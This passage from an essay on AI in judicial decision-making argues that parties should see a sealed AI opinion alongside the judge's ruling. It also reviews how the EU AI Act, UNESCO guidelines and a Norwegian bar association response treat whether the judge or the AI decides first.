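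The parties should see the AI opinion even when it agrees with the judge. If the judge and the AI have both overlooked the same email, comparing their opinions won't reveal the omission, but the party who wrote the email may notice at once. In California, where judges can already issue tentative rulings, the court could publish the AI opinion with the tentative ruling and let the lawyers discuss both at the hearing.

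Disclosure will make some losing parties angrier, because they will learn that an AI would have ruled for them, and they may appeal more often. If the judge gave good reasons for her view, this is mostly an inconvenience. A court that hid the disagreement to avoid appeals would withhold from the losing side the information the procedure exists to produce.

### What existing rules say about the order

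The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them properly, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't specify whether that person should form their own view before seeing the output.

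Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough, given how little the warnings about risk scores changed people's bail decisions. The article comes closer to requiring separate judgments for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. The drafters evidently thought independent checks worthwhile where a system might identify the wrong person, but they didn't require them for a system's assessment of guilt.

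Article 6 of the Act does give some weight to the order of work, since a system may fall outside the high-risk category if it only improves the result of work a person has already completed. A tool that corrects the grammar of a finished ruling would probably qualify. A tool that produces a sealed opinion, which the judge reads only after recording hers, probably wouldn't, because it generates its own conclusion on the facts and law.

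The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

UNESCO launched guidelines for AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. HackerNoon describes 15 principles on ethical use and human rights that cover a tool's whole life, but mentions no rule on whether the human or the AI should decide first. It also cites a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44 per cent of people working in justice systems had used AI for their work, but only 9 per cent had received any training or information about it. Judges would find a rule about order hard to follow if they had never been told why it mattered.

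Norway's court administration has drafted guidance that would let judges use AI to draft summaries of the facts, improve their language, check consistency and make templates from earlier cases. According to *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg, 2026), the Norwegian bar association replied in October 2026 that AI shouldn't evaluate evidence, apply the law or write the reasons for a ruling. It fears that a well-written AI draft could frame the judge's analysis even if she meant to use it only as a tool. It also wants clearer limits, mandatory controls and a record of how judges use AI.

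The association would at most accept AI for language, structure and proofreading after the judge has finished the substance of her text. This human-first rule is stricter than the draft on factual summaries, which a judge might read before she has made up her mind. It would keep the AI from influencing the judge's reasoning, but it would also rule out a sealed AI opinion on the case, so nobody would find out when an AI might have caught her mistake.
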